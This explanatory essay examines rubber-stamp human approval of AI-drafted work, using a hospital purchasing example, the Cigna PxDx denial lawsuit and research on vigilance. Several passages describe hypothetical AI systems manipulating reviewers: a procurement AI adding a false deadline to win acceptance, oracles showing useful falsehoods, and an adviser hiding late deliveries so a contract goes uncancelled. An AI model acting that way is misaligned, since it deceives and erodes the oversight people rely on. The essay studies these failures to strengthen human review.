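# Rubber-stamp review of AI work and the unacknowledged delegation of goals

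## Deliverables, goals and the person who approves

Rubber-stamp review means approving a piece of work without really judging it. The habit is much older than computers, but it has become a question of AI safety because many organisations now let AI systems produce work on the condition that a person approves each piece before it takes effect. A coding assistant submits a change to a program as a pull request, which someone must approve before the change is added to the program. A clinic's software drafts a referral letter and a doctor signs it. People call such arrangements safe because the AI only produces text and a person decides what happens next.

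That assurance is only as good as the person's judgment, which can weaken under a heavy workload or after a long run of work without mistakes. The person may then approve drafts without properly reviewing them, even though the procedure still includes an approval step. Whether the organisation has then handed the AI more than drafting depends on what it means to hand over a goal.

### A letter about a boiler

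A *deliverable* is a bounded piece of work that an AI hands over for judgment, such as a document, plan, order or code change. For example, if a tenant's boiler fails and the tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to the landlord, the letter is a deliverable. The tenant can read all of it, and the landlord doesn't see it until the tenant sends it.

Whether an *output-directed objective* is met depends only on the qualities of the deliverable, not on what happens afterwards. One example is "Write a polite letter that describes the fault and cites the repair clause." The chatbot can fully meet this objective even if nobody ever sends the letter. Anyone with the letter and the lease can check whether it has done so.

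A *world-directed objective* is met when a certain state of affairs holds in the world, and outputs are a means to it. An example is "The flat has heating by Friday", and reading the letter can't settle whether that has come true. A rude letter might get the heating fixed, and so might a false one. A letter that invents a newborn baby in the flat could well work better than an honest one, and nothing in the objective counts against it.

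*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses shorter examples to draw a similar distinction between a tool, which carries out an instruction such as "send this email" or "translate this text", and an agent, which pursues an outcome such as "increase customer satisfaction". Sending an email also changes something in the world, so the examples separate a specified act from an open-ended result. Translation is the clearer example of an output-directed task.

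Wording can hide the difference. "Write the letter most likely to get the boiler repaired by Friday" sounds like a request for a letter with a certain quality. Let U(w) equal 1 if the heating works by Friday in world w, and 0 if it does not. Each possible letter x then has a score, S(x) = E[U(w) | the tenant sends x], which is the probability of a repair after that letter. Formally, S is a function of the letter alone, and any objective about the world can be turned into a score on outputs in the same way. But nobody can compute S without predicting how the landlord will react, and the letter with the invented baby may score highest. S differs from a count of spelling mistakes because it depends on the consequences of the letter, and that dependence is what matters.

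*Goal delegation* means giving a system an outcome to bring about in the world and letting it choose and carry out the means. A tenant who gives an AI agent an email account, a payment card and the instruction "get the heating fixed by Friday" has delegated a goal. The agent might write to the landlord, complain to the council or book a plumber at weekend rates. If an adviser who knows what the tenant wants only suggests these options, the tenant has not delegated the goal, because the tenant still chooses and acts.

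The distinction predates present-day AI. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi treated a delegated task as an action paired with the state of the world that results from it. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and expects the contractor only to carry it out. In open delegation, the client asks the contractor "to bring it about that" something is so, and the contractor searches for a plan, chooses among alternatives and adapts to what it finds. Many tasks fall in between, and Falcone and Castelfranchi thought some openness unavoidable because a client rarely knows enough about local conditions to specify everything. Goal delegation, as defined above, is towards the open end of this scale.

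Users of today's agents often knowingly hand over discretion along with the labour. An instruction like "fix a piece of code" leaves the agent to interpret the request, plan the work and decide how to report on it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August. People care about that discretion separately from the result. The paper describes earlier work by Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often regretted a delegation when the agent had overstepped its permission, even where they rated the final output a success.

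Reviewing deliverables looks like the cautious alternative. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility among the features that should determine how much freedom a delegate gets. People can discard a drafted email but cannot recall one sent to an outsider, so sending calls for stricter safeguards than drafting. An approval button sits on the border between the two, because the work is easy to discard until someone clicks it.

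### Tool AI, planning oracles and services

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, proposed "tool AI" as a safer design than the goal-pursuing agents that preoccupied the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. In Karnofsky's account, a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity and shows the result, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and executes the action. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the execution can leave the execution out.

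Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied later that year that there are also hidden dangers in a planning oracle, a system that outputs plans for people to carry out but does not try to make them do so. The oracle still needs a rule for choosing what to show. It may show a useful falsehood if the rule rewards good outcomes, or a gloomy forecast that fulfils itself if the rule rewards accurate beliefs. He added that people may be unable to check the plan at all, as when the oracle gives them a DNA sequence and they cannot verify for themselves how the resulting protein will fold.

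*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a growing range of services, each with a bounded task, rather than one all-purpose agent. Drexler's standard example is translation. The system receives text, returns a translation and the episode ends, so even a system that knows an immense amount about the world has no use for plans about the world's future. He extends the model to design and planning, and argues that developers can optimise advice without optimising it to win acceptance.

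These positions differ on what goes on inside the machine, but they all leave a person to evaluate its output. Karnofsky's driver looks at the map and may prefer another road. Drexler expected people to keep strategic decisions partly because they can evaluate the advice they receive, and Yudkowsky doubted that they always could. Karnofsky also foresaw less of this evaluation. In a passage on how a tool might gather data, he suggested letting it skip particular human reviews of its proposals once it had become clear that these "work as intended". In that case, somebody deliberately removes a safeguard after looking at a track record. A reviewer who drifts into approving everything also removes the safeguard, but without checking the track record or deciding to remove it.

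Two recent papers take up this idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that its developers would train to be non-agentic, and concedes that its answers would still affect the world through the users who act on them. According to the paper, this influence would be worrying if the system had real-world goals of its own. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) goes further, arguing that people consult an oracle precisely because they want its answer to influence them. Banning influence would therefore make the oracle useless, so safety has to come from something else.

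*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes separating the component that predicts from whatever acts. The predictor stays indifferent to consequences, and explicit, audited program code or "external human processes" take the actions. An office where a person approves AI drafts is one such human process, and decisions are nominally made there.

### Four hundred orders a week

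Suppose a hospital group buys its supplies with the help of an AI. A ward files a request, such as sixty boxes of medium gloves by Thursday. The AI checks the contracts and price lists, chooses a supplier and a delivery date, and drafts a purchase order. The draft waits in a queue until the purchasing officer approves it or sends it back. Once she approves it, the purchasing software sends the order, and the group owes the supplier money. The AI drafts 400 orders a week, and one officer handles them all. If she spent a forty-hour week on nothing else, she would have six minutes for each.

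The official task, "draft an order that meets this request", is output-directed. An auditor could check the order's item, quantity and date against the request without knowing whether any gloves ever arrived. The purpose behind the task, keeping the hospitals supplied at low cost, is world-directed, because achieving it depends on actual stock and spending over months.

An order can match the request and still work against the purpose. A ward may ask for gloves out of habit while three months' supply sits in a basement that nobody has entered in the stock records, or the supplier with the lowest price may have missed its last two deliveries. A draft for double the requested quantity, on the other hand, may be the better purchase if the price goes up next month. If anyone judges individual orders against the purpose, it is the officer who reads the drafts. She will catch some of these cases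 because she talks to the wards and remembers which deliveries came late.

The ward asked for gloves without naming a supplier, so the AI chooses one, which makes even this drafting job open delegation to a degree. A single choice hardly matters, but four hundred a week amount to a purchasing policy, and the officer could approve every order on its merits without ever seeing that policy. If the AI always picks the cheapest listed firm, the group may find after a year that it depends on a single glove supplier, even though every order met its request.

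*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with AI agents in supply chains, distinguishes authority from autonomy, which the hospital group could easily confuse. Authority determines which decisions an agent may make, while autonomy is how independently it makes them in practice. In the purchasing office, the AI's authority is fixed, since it may draft orders but not buy. Its autonomy depends on what the officer does with her six minutes. In the first month, she checks each draft against the request and telephones a ward when a quantity looks odd. A year later, she may be selecting the whole queue and clicking "approve", without catching bad orders. This can happen without any change to the rules, the contract or the code. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that goal-pursuing agents will replace tools, more because of economic incentives than deliberate choice. But the hospital group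 could end up with nobody choosing among the AI's suggestions even if it keeps the same tool.

Falcone and Castelfranchi's scheme covers this case. A client who delegates a task must also keep the job of checking it, pass that job to the contractor or a third party, or give it up. This can happen explicitly or implicitly, for instance through people's roles or earlier dealings. The hospital group explicitly kept the check when it wrote an approving officer into the procedure. An officer who no longer reads the drafts implicitly gives it up on the group's behalf, probably without telling anyone.

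If the officer stops checking the AI's orders, has the hospital group given the AI the purpose as well as the drafting? Giving up the check does not change the task. The AI is still instructed to draft orders that match requests. It does not chase late deliveries, and if a request came in for a ward that had closed the week before, it would draft the same order. But its choice of supplier is now the group's choice, the purchasing software carries that choice out, and no person weighs any order against supply and cost.

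## What a working review adds to safety

A *review* is a person's examination of a piece of work in which their decision depends on the work's merits. A purchasing officer who approves a good order has reviewed it only if she would have sent back a bad one.

Her reviews do more for the hospital group than catch mistakes. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that policymakers who put a person into an automated process rarely specify that person's role. They list nine possible roles, some of which require no judgment, such as keeping someone in a job. Several of the others matter for safety in the purchasing office.

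### What the officer does

The most obvious safety benefit of a working review is that it stops bad deliverables. If a ward asks for sixty boxes of gloves and the AI drafts an order for sixty cases of ten boxes each, the officer sends it back. Some drafts are wrong only in context. Latex gloves may match the request at the lowest price, but the officer may know that the ward has a patient with a latex allergy. Crootof and colleagues call fixing this kind of error situational correction. Their medical example is software that assumes a blood transfusion will be possible, although the patient is a Jehovah's Witness.

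Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. An audit found that 93% of the accusations MIDAS made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case, which is still a terrible error rate. The reviewed cases may have been different to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure how much the reviewers helped.

Sometimes several orders would be defensible. Suppose one glove maker is the cheapest, another delivers in two days instead of nine, and a third costs more but lets outside inspectors into its factories. The ward's request doesn't settle how much a safer factory is worth to the hospital group. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts judgments about justice and fairness as part of human oversight, along with detecting faults.

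Drexler would have the AI offer a set of options with their costs, benefits and risks, because people's preferences may not reduce to a known formula. He suggests judging the options by Pareto criteria, which rule out an option if another is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. The officer's queue shows her only one draft for each request, so she can refuse the cheapest supplier but can't see what she would get instead.

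A review also helps by delaying action. If a supplier mistakenly sends out a price list in pence instead of pounds one night, the AI might draft two hundred orders for gloves that seem cheap before morning. Those orders will still be awaiting review when the supplier calls to correct the mistake. Crootof and colleagues call this a friction role, and suggest that regulators could curb high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade.

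How much a review adds to safety depends partly on what the software does when nobody responds. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a required approval to a gate and a veto option to a switch. The hospital group has a gate, so no orders go out while the officer is off sick. If the software sent every order after a day unless she objected, they would all go out in her absence. A required approval remains a gate "however routine" it becomes, so even an officer who reads nothing delays the orders until she approves them.

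Reading the drafts every week teaches the officer how the AI behaves. After the third order for cases instead of boxes, she may notice that all three went to a supplier whose catalogue calls both cases and boxes "units", and ask someone to fix the software. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, which draws on many outputs to redesign the system or the work around it. For example, monthly totals by supplier would show the growing dependence on one glove firm that no single order reveals. But somebody has to collect the corrections, because if the officer changes the quantity herself and tells nobody, the AI will make the same mistake next week.

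The officer may also have to explain a decision, such as when a supplier asks why it lost the glove business. If she compared the suppliers before approving the order, she can answer that its last two deliveries were late. Otherwise she can only look at the order afterwards and think of a reason it might have been right. Crootof and colleagues call that a post hoc rationalisation and note that it can still make a decision look more legitimate. They think it may be fair to hold a person responsible if she had the power, information, judgment and time to decide. The officer has six minutes for each order, so she may not have enough time.

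The number of orders the officer sends back is a poor measure of what her review adds. If every draft in a week is sound, a careful officer and a careless one will both approve all 400. Baum and Laux discuss a supervisor who watches a process and deliberately doesn't step in. She changes none of the outputs but still contributes, because she would have stopped a defective one. A run of good orders can't show whether the officer would have done the same.

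### Advice that gains nothing from persuasion

Some of a drafting AI's safety depends on what its developers made it optimise, not on the officer. If a draft scores well only for matching the ward's request, misleading the officer doesn't improve the score, whether or not she reads the draft. The case is harder when the hospital group wants advice on reaching an outcome, such as spending less on gloves next year.

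Drexler concedes that an AI isn't safe just because it only gives advice. Advice produces results only if the client takes it, so developers who optimise advice for its results also optimise it to be accepted. A capable system might win acceptance by distorting its estimates of costs and risks.

Drexler's remedy is to optimise advice for the results that would follow if the client accepted it. The expected value of those results, given acceptance, does not depend on how likely acceptance is, so the system gains nothing by making acceptance more likely.

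Drexler makes the argument in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Let P(accepted | a) be the probability that the client accepts advice a, and V(a if accepted) the expected value of what follows if the client does. Suppose that rejected advice is worth zero. An AI that optimises for results then chooses the advice with the highest value of

P(accepted | a) × V(a if accepted).

An AI that follows Drexler's remedy chooses the advice with the highest V(a if accepted) and leaves P out.

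Say the AI can recommend either of two glove contracts. Splitting the business between two firms would save £100,000 a year but create more paperwork. If the AI describes this option plainly, the officer has a 40% chance of accepting it. Giving all the business to one firm would save £60,000. The AI presents this option with a false warning that the offer ends tonight, which raises the chance of acceptance to 90%.

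An AI that optimises for results weights each proposal by the chance that the officer will accept it. The split contract comes to 0.4 × £100,000 = £40,000 and the single contract to 0.9 × £60,000 = £54,000, so the AI recommends the single contract and tells the lie. Under Drexler's rule, it compares £100,000 with £60,000 and recommends the split contract. The recommendations differ only because the officer is more likely to accept the single contract.

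Suppose the AI could attach the same false deadline to the split contract, raising its chance of acceptance to 80%. The product doubles to £80,000, so an AI that optimises for results gains from lying even when it recommends the better plan. Under Drexler's rule, the honest and dishonest versions tie at £100,000. Drexler calls such advice "neutral" about acceptance, which is a weaker standard than honesty. The rule neither rewards nor penalises the lie, so the developers need a separate accuracy requirement to break the tie.

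Arbital's *User maximization*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, warns that a developer who includes the user's response in the quantity to be maximised has told the AI to optimise the user.

The planning oracle, which Yudkowsky discussed in his reply to Karnofsky, applies Drexler's idea to whole plans. Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* divides a standard agent's work into five steps: observing the world, modeling it, forecasting the effects of possible policies, choosing a policy by its consequences and carrying it out. If such an agent can only output a plan π₀ for people, it chooses the plan by E[U | do(π₀)], the expected utility of outputting it, counting the effects of whatever people then do. A planning oracle chooses by E[U | do(π₀), HumansObeyPlan], the expected utility if people carry the plan out.

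The standard agent's quantity is an average over two cases:

E[U | do(π₀)] = P(obey | do(π₀)) × E[U | do(π₀), obey] + P(not obey | do(π₀)) × E[U | do(π₀), not obey].

If the utility is zero when people ignore the plan, the second term disappears, leaving the probability of acceptance times the value if accepted, as in the glove example. The planning oracle omits that probability.

The oracle therefore differs from the agent in how it chooses, as well as in leaving the execution to people. Arbital warns that leaving the execution to people is not enough. If developers merely restrict an ordinary agent to writing text that people may treat as suggestions, it acts through its writing, and its readers become part of the environment it optimises. Limiting an AI to writing drafts therefore does not by itself make a workflow safe. A person decides whether to act on each draft, but the AI may still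 be optimising that person's decision.

### Where the objective can fail

Developers also have to get a system to follow Drexler's rule, and rewarding it for accurate forecasts can make it less likely to do so. The client takes only one option and nobody finds out how the others would have gone, so only the forecast for the chosen option gets a score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm, which also works for gloves.

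Suppose that firm A has a 50% chance of delivering on time and firm B a 25% chance. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports both chances honestly, the officer chooses A, and the expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If it gives A only a 20% chance and reports B's honestly, she chooses B, and the expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or about −0.56. The second score is better because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's, so the adviser gains by steering her to the worse firm.

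Hudson proves that competition can remove this incentive. When two or more advisers are scored relative to one another, steering the client towards a predictable option helps them all equally, so none gains an advantage. The main proof assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities, and the supporting experiments use a toy environment.

Even an AI that follows Drexler's rule perfectly can have the wrong V. If V counts only money saved, the top-scoring advice may be to buy thin gloves that split, and the AI can recommend them without manipulating anyone. Drexler accepts that avoiding such options depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. He also expects competition to favour advice that appeals to people over advice that serves them well.

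An AI can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, train agents to disregard whatever they could gain by changing a "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's preferences. They tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in the topics they see. The users' tastes still drifted, though less than under ordinary training, and even random recommendations moved them somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method gives safety only where side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be bad. In the purchasing office, hundreds of drafts a week might make the AI's usual supplier seem like the normal choice, even if the AI gains nothing from that.

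Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, saw a weakness in the summary that Karnofsky's tool AI gives its user. If the tool were superintelligent, he argued, its plan for a large aim would be a long series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician. People couldn't tell from the steps where the plan led, so they would have to rely on the summary, and he wrote that summarising well is "nearly the entirety of the problem".

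Suppose the developers define a good summary as one that people will later agree was good. The top plan might then be titled "cure all humans" but actually involve rewiring human minds until they agreed. The developers can't solve this by asking people to compare summaries, because people don't know the plans being summarized. Armstrong thought spot checks would help only a little.

One reader objected that Armstrong was assuming an opaque system, and that people could inspect a transparent one's reasoning. A purchase order is easier to inspect than a plan to cure all disease, because the officer can read the item, quantity, price and supplier herself. But if the draft adds "best value of 31 suppliers", that line summarizes a comparison she hasn't seen. Baum and Laux distinguish judgments that people form independently of a system from those they form through it, and argue that a person's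 value as a check often depends on which kind they form. If the officer relies on the line about 31 suppliers, she is partly checking the AI's work against the AI's own account of it.

Armstrong also noted that a plan achieves little if people abandon it halfway. A tool that ranks plans by their results will therefore favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. Drexler's rule prevents this only if "accepted" covers the whole plan. If it covers just the signature on a one-year glove contract that the officer can cancel in March, hiding the late deliveries from her until April could raise V. Arbital's condition that people obey the plan prevents this if it means obeying the plan to the end.

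The hospital group therefore has two sources of safety, the AI's objective and the officer who reviews its work. If the objective is well chosen, the AI gains nothing by misleading her. The objective also stays the same from the first order of the week to the last, unless someone changes it, for instance by training the AI on her approvals. But if V leaves out whether the gloves split, the group depends on the officer to notice, and she may miss it when she is tired.

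## When an approval is only a formality

Two rates describe how well the purchasing officer reviews the AI's orders. Her *detection rate*, d, is the share of bad orders she stops. Her *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of good orders she stops. If she stops six bad orders in ten and one good order in twenty, d is 60% and f is 5%.

A *rubber stamp* is an approval that a bad deliverable is about as likely to get as a good one, so d and f are about equal. An officer who approves everything is rubber-stamping, because both her rates are zero. An officer who sends back every twentieth order without looking at it is also rubber-stamping, although her regular refusals may make it look as if she is applying standards.

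### What an approval tells the hospital group

Suppose that a share q of the AI's drafts is bad. The bad drafts that get past the officer make up q(1−d) of the queue, and the good drafts that get past her make up (1−q)(1−f). Among the orders she approves, the share of bad ones is therefore

q(1−d) / [q(1−d) + (1−q)(1−f)].

If d equals f, the same factor multiplies every term and cancels, which leaves q. The approved orders then contain the same proportion of bad ones as the original queue, so her approval carries no information about whether an order is good, though it still delays the orders.

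Her approval multiplies the odds that an order is bad by (1−d)/(1−f). With d at 60% and f at 5%, that factor is about 0.42, so her approval cuts the odds by more than half. For a rubber stamp the factor is 1, so approval leaves the odds unchanged. The factor can also be higher than 1. If the AI departs from a ward's request only to correct the ward's mistakes, an officer who sends back every departure is stopping good orders, and the orders she approves are worse on average than the queue as a whole.

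Say that 2% of the drafts are bad, which makes 8 of the 400 orders each week, and that the officer always sends back 5% of the good ones. On average, her detection rate then has these effects:

| Detection rate | Bad orders approved per week | Bad share of approved orders | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.21% | 93.3% |
| 60% | 3.2 | 0.85% | 93.9% |
| 30% | 5.6 | 1.48% | 94.5% |
| 5% | 7.6 | 2.00% | 95.0% |

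At 5% she is rubber-stamping. More than twice as many bad orders get through as at 60%, but her approval rate is only 1.1 percentage points higher.

### Why the approval rate gives no warning

A manager who wonders whether the officer still checks anything will probably look at her approval rate, because the purchasing software records it anyway. The approval rate is

1 − qd − (1−q)f.

With q at 2%, catching every bad order instead of none lowers the approval rate by only two points. There are 49 good orders for every bad one, so a change in the false-alarm rate moves the approval rate 49 times as much as an equal change in the detection rate. The approval rate therefore mostly measures how often the officer rejects good orders.

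Sending back good orders can completely hide the fact that an officer has stopped checking. If about 2% of orders are bad, an officer who catches 60% of them and sends back 3.9% of the good ones approves 95% of the queue. An officer who returns every twentieth order unread also approves 95%, so a manager could not tell the two apart from their totals, even after ten years.

Even if the false-alarm rate never changed, the weekly figures would be hard to interpret. The officer who catches 60% returns about 24 orders a week and the one who catches 5% returns 20, but chance alone often changes the weekly count by four or more.

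A high approval rate, such as the 97% figure for Claude Code, might mean that the AI is good or that nobody is checking its work. The rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

The share of returned orders that are bad is more revealing. It is about one in five when the officer catches 60% of bad orders, but one in fifty, the same as in the queue, when she is rubber-stamping. Someone else has to judge which orders were bad, unless the group plants errors in the queue and counts how many she catches.

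### Hard cases

An approval can be a rubber stamp even when the reviewer works hard. Suppose a temporary worker covers for the officer and spends the full six minutes on every order. He doesn't know the wards or the suppliers, so he sends back whatever looks odd to him. Good orders look odd to him as often as bad ones, so his approvals are rubber stamps. More time wouldn't help him, but a list of what each ward normally uses might. A person who approves the DNA sequence in Yudkowsky's example is in the same position.

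An officer who stops reading orders because the AI has a good record is also rubber-stamping, even if she is right to trust it. Although 98% of the orders she approves are good, that share would be the same without her approval, which would not protect the group if the AI got worse. If a faulty price list raised the share of bad drafts to 10%, all 40 bad orders would go through each week, whereas an officer who caught 60% of them would let through 16. Using the record to decide which orders to read closely is different, because if she reads every order from the supplier with the confusing catalogue and skims the rest, her approval of that supplier's orders still depends on their merits.

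Random checks are harder to classify. Suppose the officer reads 40 of the 400 orders, chosen at random, catches 60% of the bad ones among them and approves the other 360 unread. She stops about one bad order every two weeks, and 7.5 of the 8 bad orders in an average week still get through. Her approval of each unread order is a rubber stamp, but she reads 2,080 orders a year and finds about 25 bad ones, so she would probably notice if the AI's work got much worse. If a bad order in the sample makes her open the rest of the queue, the orders outside the sample also get some protection. The sample works well as an audit as long as the records show which orders she read, so that nobody mistakes the other 360 approvals for reviews.

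Some reviewers catch only gross errors. Suppose two of the week's eight bad orders are absurd, such as 6,000 boxes of gloves for a ward with ten beds, and the other six are wrong only in context, such as latex gloves for a patient with a latex allergy. The officer stops both absurd orders but stops the others only 5% of the time, as often as she stops good orders. Her overall detection rate is about 29%, well above her false-alarm rate, so her approval is a rubber stamp only for errors that depend on context. The group could reasonably rely on her to catch the absurd orders, but not the other six.

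Finally, the software might ask for approval too late. Suppose it sends each order as soon as the AI drafts it, the supplier starts making custom surgical packs that it won't take back, and the next morning the software asks the officer to approve the order. She can't stop anything, so both her rates are zero however well she judges the order. This fits the definition of a rubber stamp, but "notification" is more accurate. Her complaints may still improve next week's drafts. If the supplier accepted cancellations for a day and she looked in time, she would actually be reviewing the orders. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against the related mistake of treating the existence of a takeover button as proof that a person has effective control.

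### The doctors who signed Cigna's denials

A well-documented dispute over this kind of approval concerns the American health insurer Cigna, which uses a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to process bills for certain tests and treatments. The software checks whether Cigna's list allows the procedure's code to be combined with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If it does, the software pays the bill. If not, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, to sign off on a proposed denial, so the doctor's approval means refusing to pay.

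In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022. According to the internal documents behind the report, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or roughly 100 hours in total. The purchasing officer's six minutes per order is 300 times as long as the doctors' average. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February.

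A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit," and said a batch of 50 took ten seconds. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records.

Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to former executives, the usual process could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small bills. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these denials. He said that having doctors go through each one would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more of them. By his account, Cigna designed the process so that its doctors would sign without reading, whereas the purchasing officer might drift into the habit.

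One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had taken. The test had confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his doctor suspected, but Cigna wrote that it was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

A single wrong denial can't show how many of the others were wrong. Appeals wouldn't show it either if few people appealed, and Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would appeal a PxDx denial.

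Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple matching software that did not use AI or an algorithm. It said that the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and took place after treatment, so patients were not denied care. Denials made this way were less than 1% of its total claims. In *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the trade publication Becker's summarised the company's account, which was that a physician reviews each claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

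Cigna also states on its website that 94% of the claims subject to PxDx are automatically approved and paid. Software paid these claims without the doctors, so the figure would be the same whether the doctors reviewed the remaining claims carefully or not at all. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx handled about five million claims in those two months.

Whether the doctors' signatures were rubber stamps depends partly on what counts as a bad denial. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, the patients describe "superficial rubber-stamping by physicians". Cigna replies that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing.

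If a denial is bad only when the software misapplied Cigna's list, bad denials should be rare, because matching codes is simple. A doctor who spent a minute on a batch of 50, an average of 1.2 seconds each, might notice an absurd one. But if a denial is bad whenever the patient needed the test, the evidence may be in a medical record that, according to the former employees, the doctors never saw. If the employees are right, the signature was a rubber stamp for errors that only the record could reveal. The published evidence doesn't include the doctors' detection or false-alarm rates for either kind of error.

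A doctor's signature alone may not satisfy the law. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software" would have difficulty complying with the state's rules, which require them to evaluate each case objectively and flexibly.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, arguing among other things that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna answered that the patients' complaint described doctors making the denials. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that defence in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's wording isn't satisfied when software decides and a medical director only "pushes the button".

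At that stage the judge had to accept the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling didn't establish what the doctors did. He allowed claims that Cigna had breached its duties in administering the plans and had violated California's unfair competition law. But he dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients couldn't pursue the remaining claims, because Cigna had presented evidence that PxDx hadn't processed their bills and they had offered none to the contrary. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

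A fourth patient left the case in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), leaving two who want to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides were still questioning witnesses in coordination with a similar case in Connecticut. They proposed deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask the court to let the case proceed as a class action and 15 March 2027 for the last written arguments on that request. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

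## How fatigue and volume reduce checking

A purchasing officer can start approving orders without reading them, even if nobody planned it. After hundreds of harmless orders, she pays less attention to the next one, and she may not have enough hours to check the whole queue thoroughly. Solving one of these problems won't necessarily solve the other.

### Harmless prompts and rare faults

*Habituation* is a weakening response to something a person encounters repeatedly without consequence. People who move in beside a railway line soon stop noticing the trains. The officer gets 400 approval requests a week from the purchasing software. If 2% of the drafts are bad, "yes" is the right answer to 392 of them. After some months she may click "yes" before she has read the supplier's name.

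Coding agents create the same conditions much faster. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file, which can mean hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

People are more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare, even if they are trying to find them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that searchers missed quadrupled. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

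People are most likely to miss the rarest kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Bad orders as a whole may make up 2% of the officer's queue, but an order of latex gloves for an allergic patient might come up only once in a thousand orders.

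Searchers who rarely find a target seem to demand more evidence before they report one, and to give up sooner. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that low prevalence typically reduces both correct detections and false alarms. An officer who changed in this way would send back fewer good orders as well as fewer bad ones, which would probably please the wards.

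Boredom may explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, the experimenters asked whether the person had just been thinking about the task or something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the groups. The experimenters controlled how often the T appeared but not whose mind wandered, so the evidence that mind wandering causes the misses is weaker than the evidence that people miss rare targets. If mind wandering is the cause, more time to look at each order won't by itself help the officer catch many more bad ones.

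The low-prevalence effect also reduces the benefit of a better AI. Suppose that 8 of the 400 weekly drafts are bad and the officer stops 60% of them, so 3.2 get through. A new version of the AI then halves the number of bad drafts to 4. If she stayed equally alert, 1.6 would get through, but if their rarity lowers her detection rate to 40%, 2.4 will. That is still fewer than before, and the number would rise above 3.2 only if her detection rate fell below 20%. If the new version had cut the bad drafts to 3, fewer would get through than before even if she caught none.

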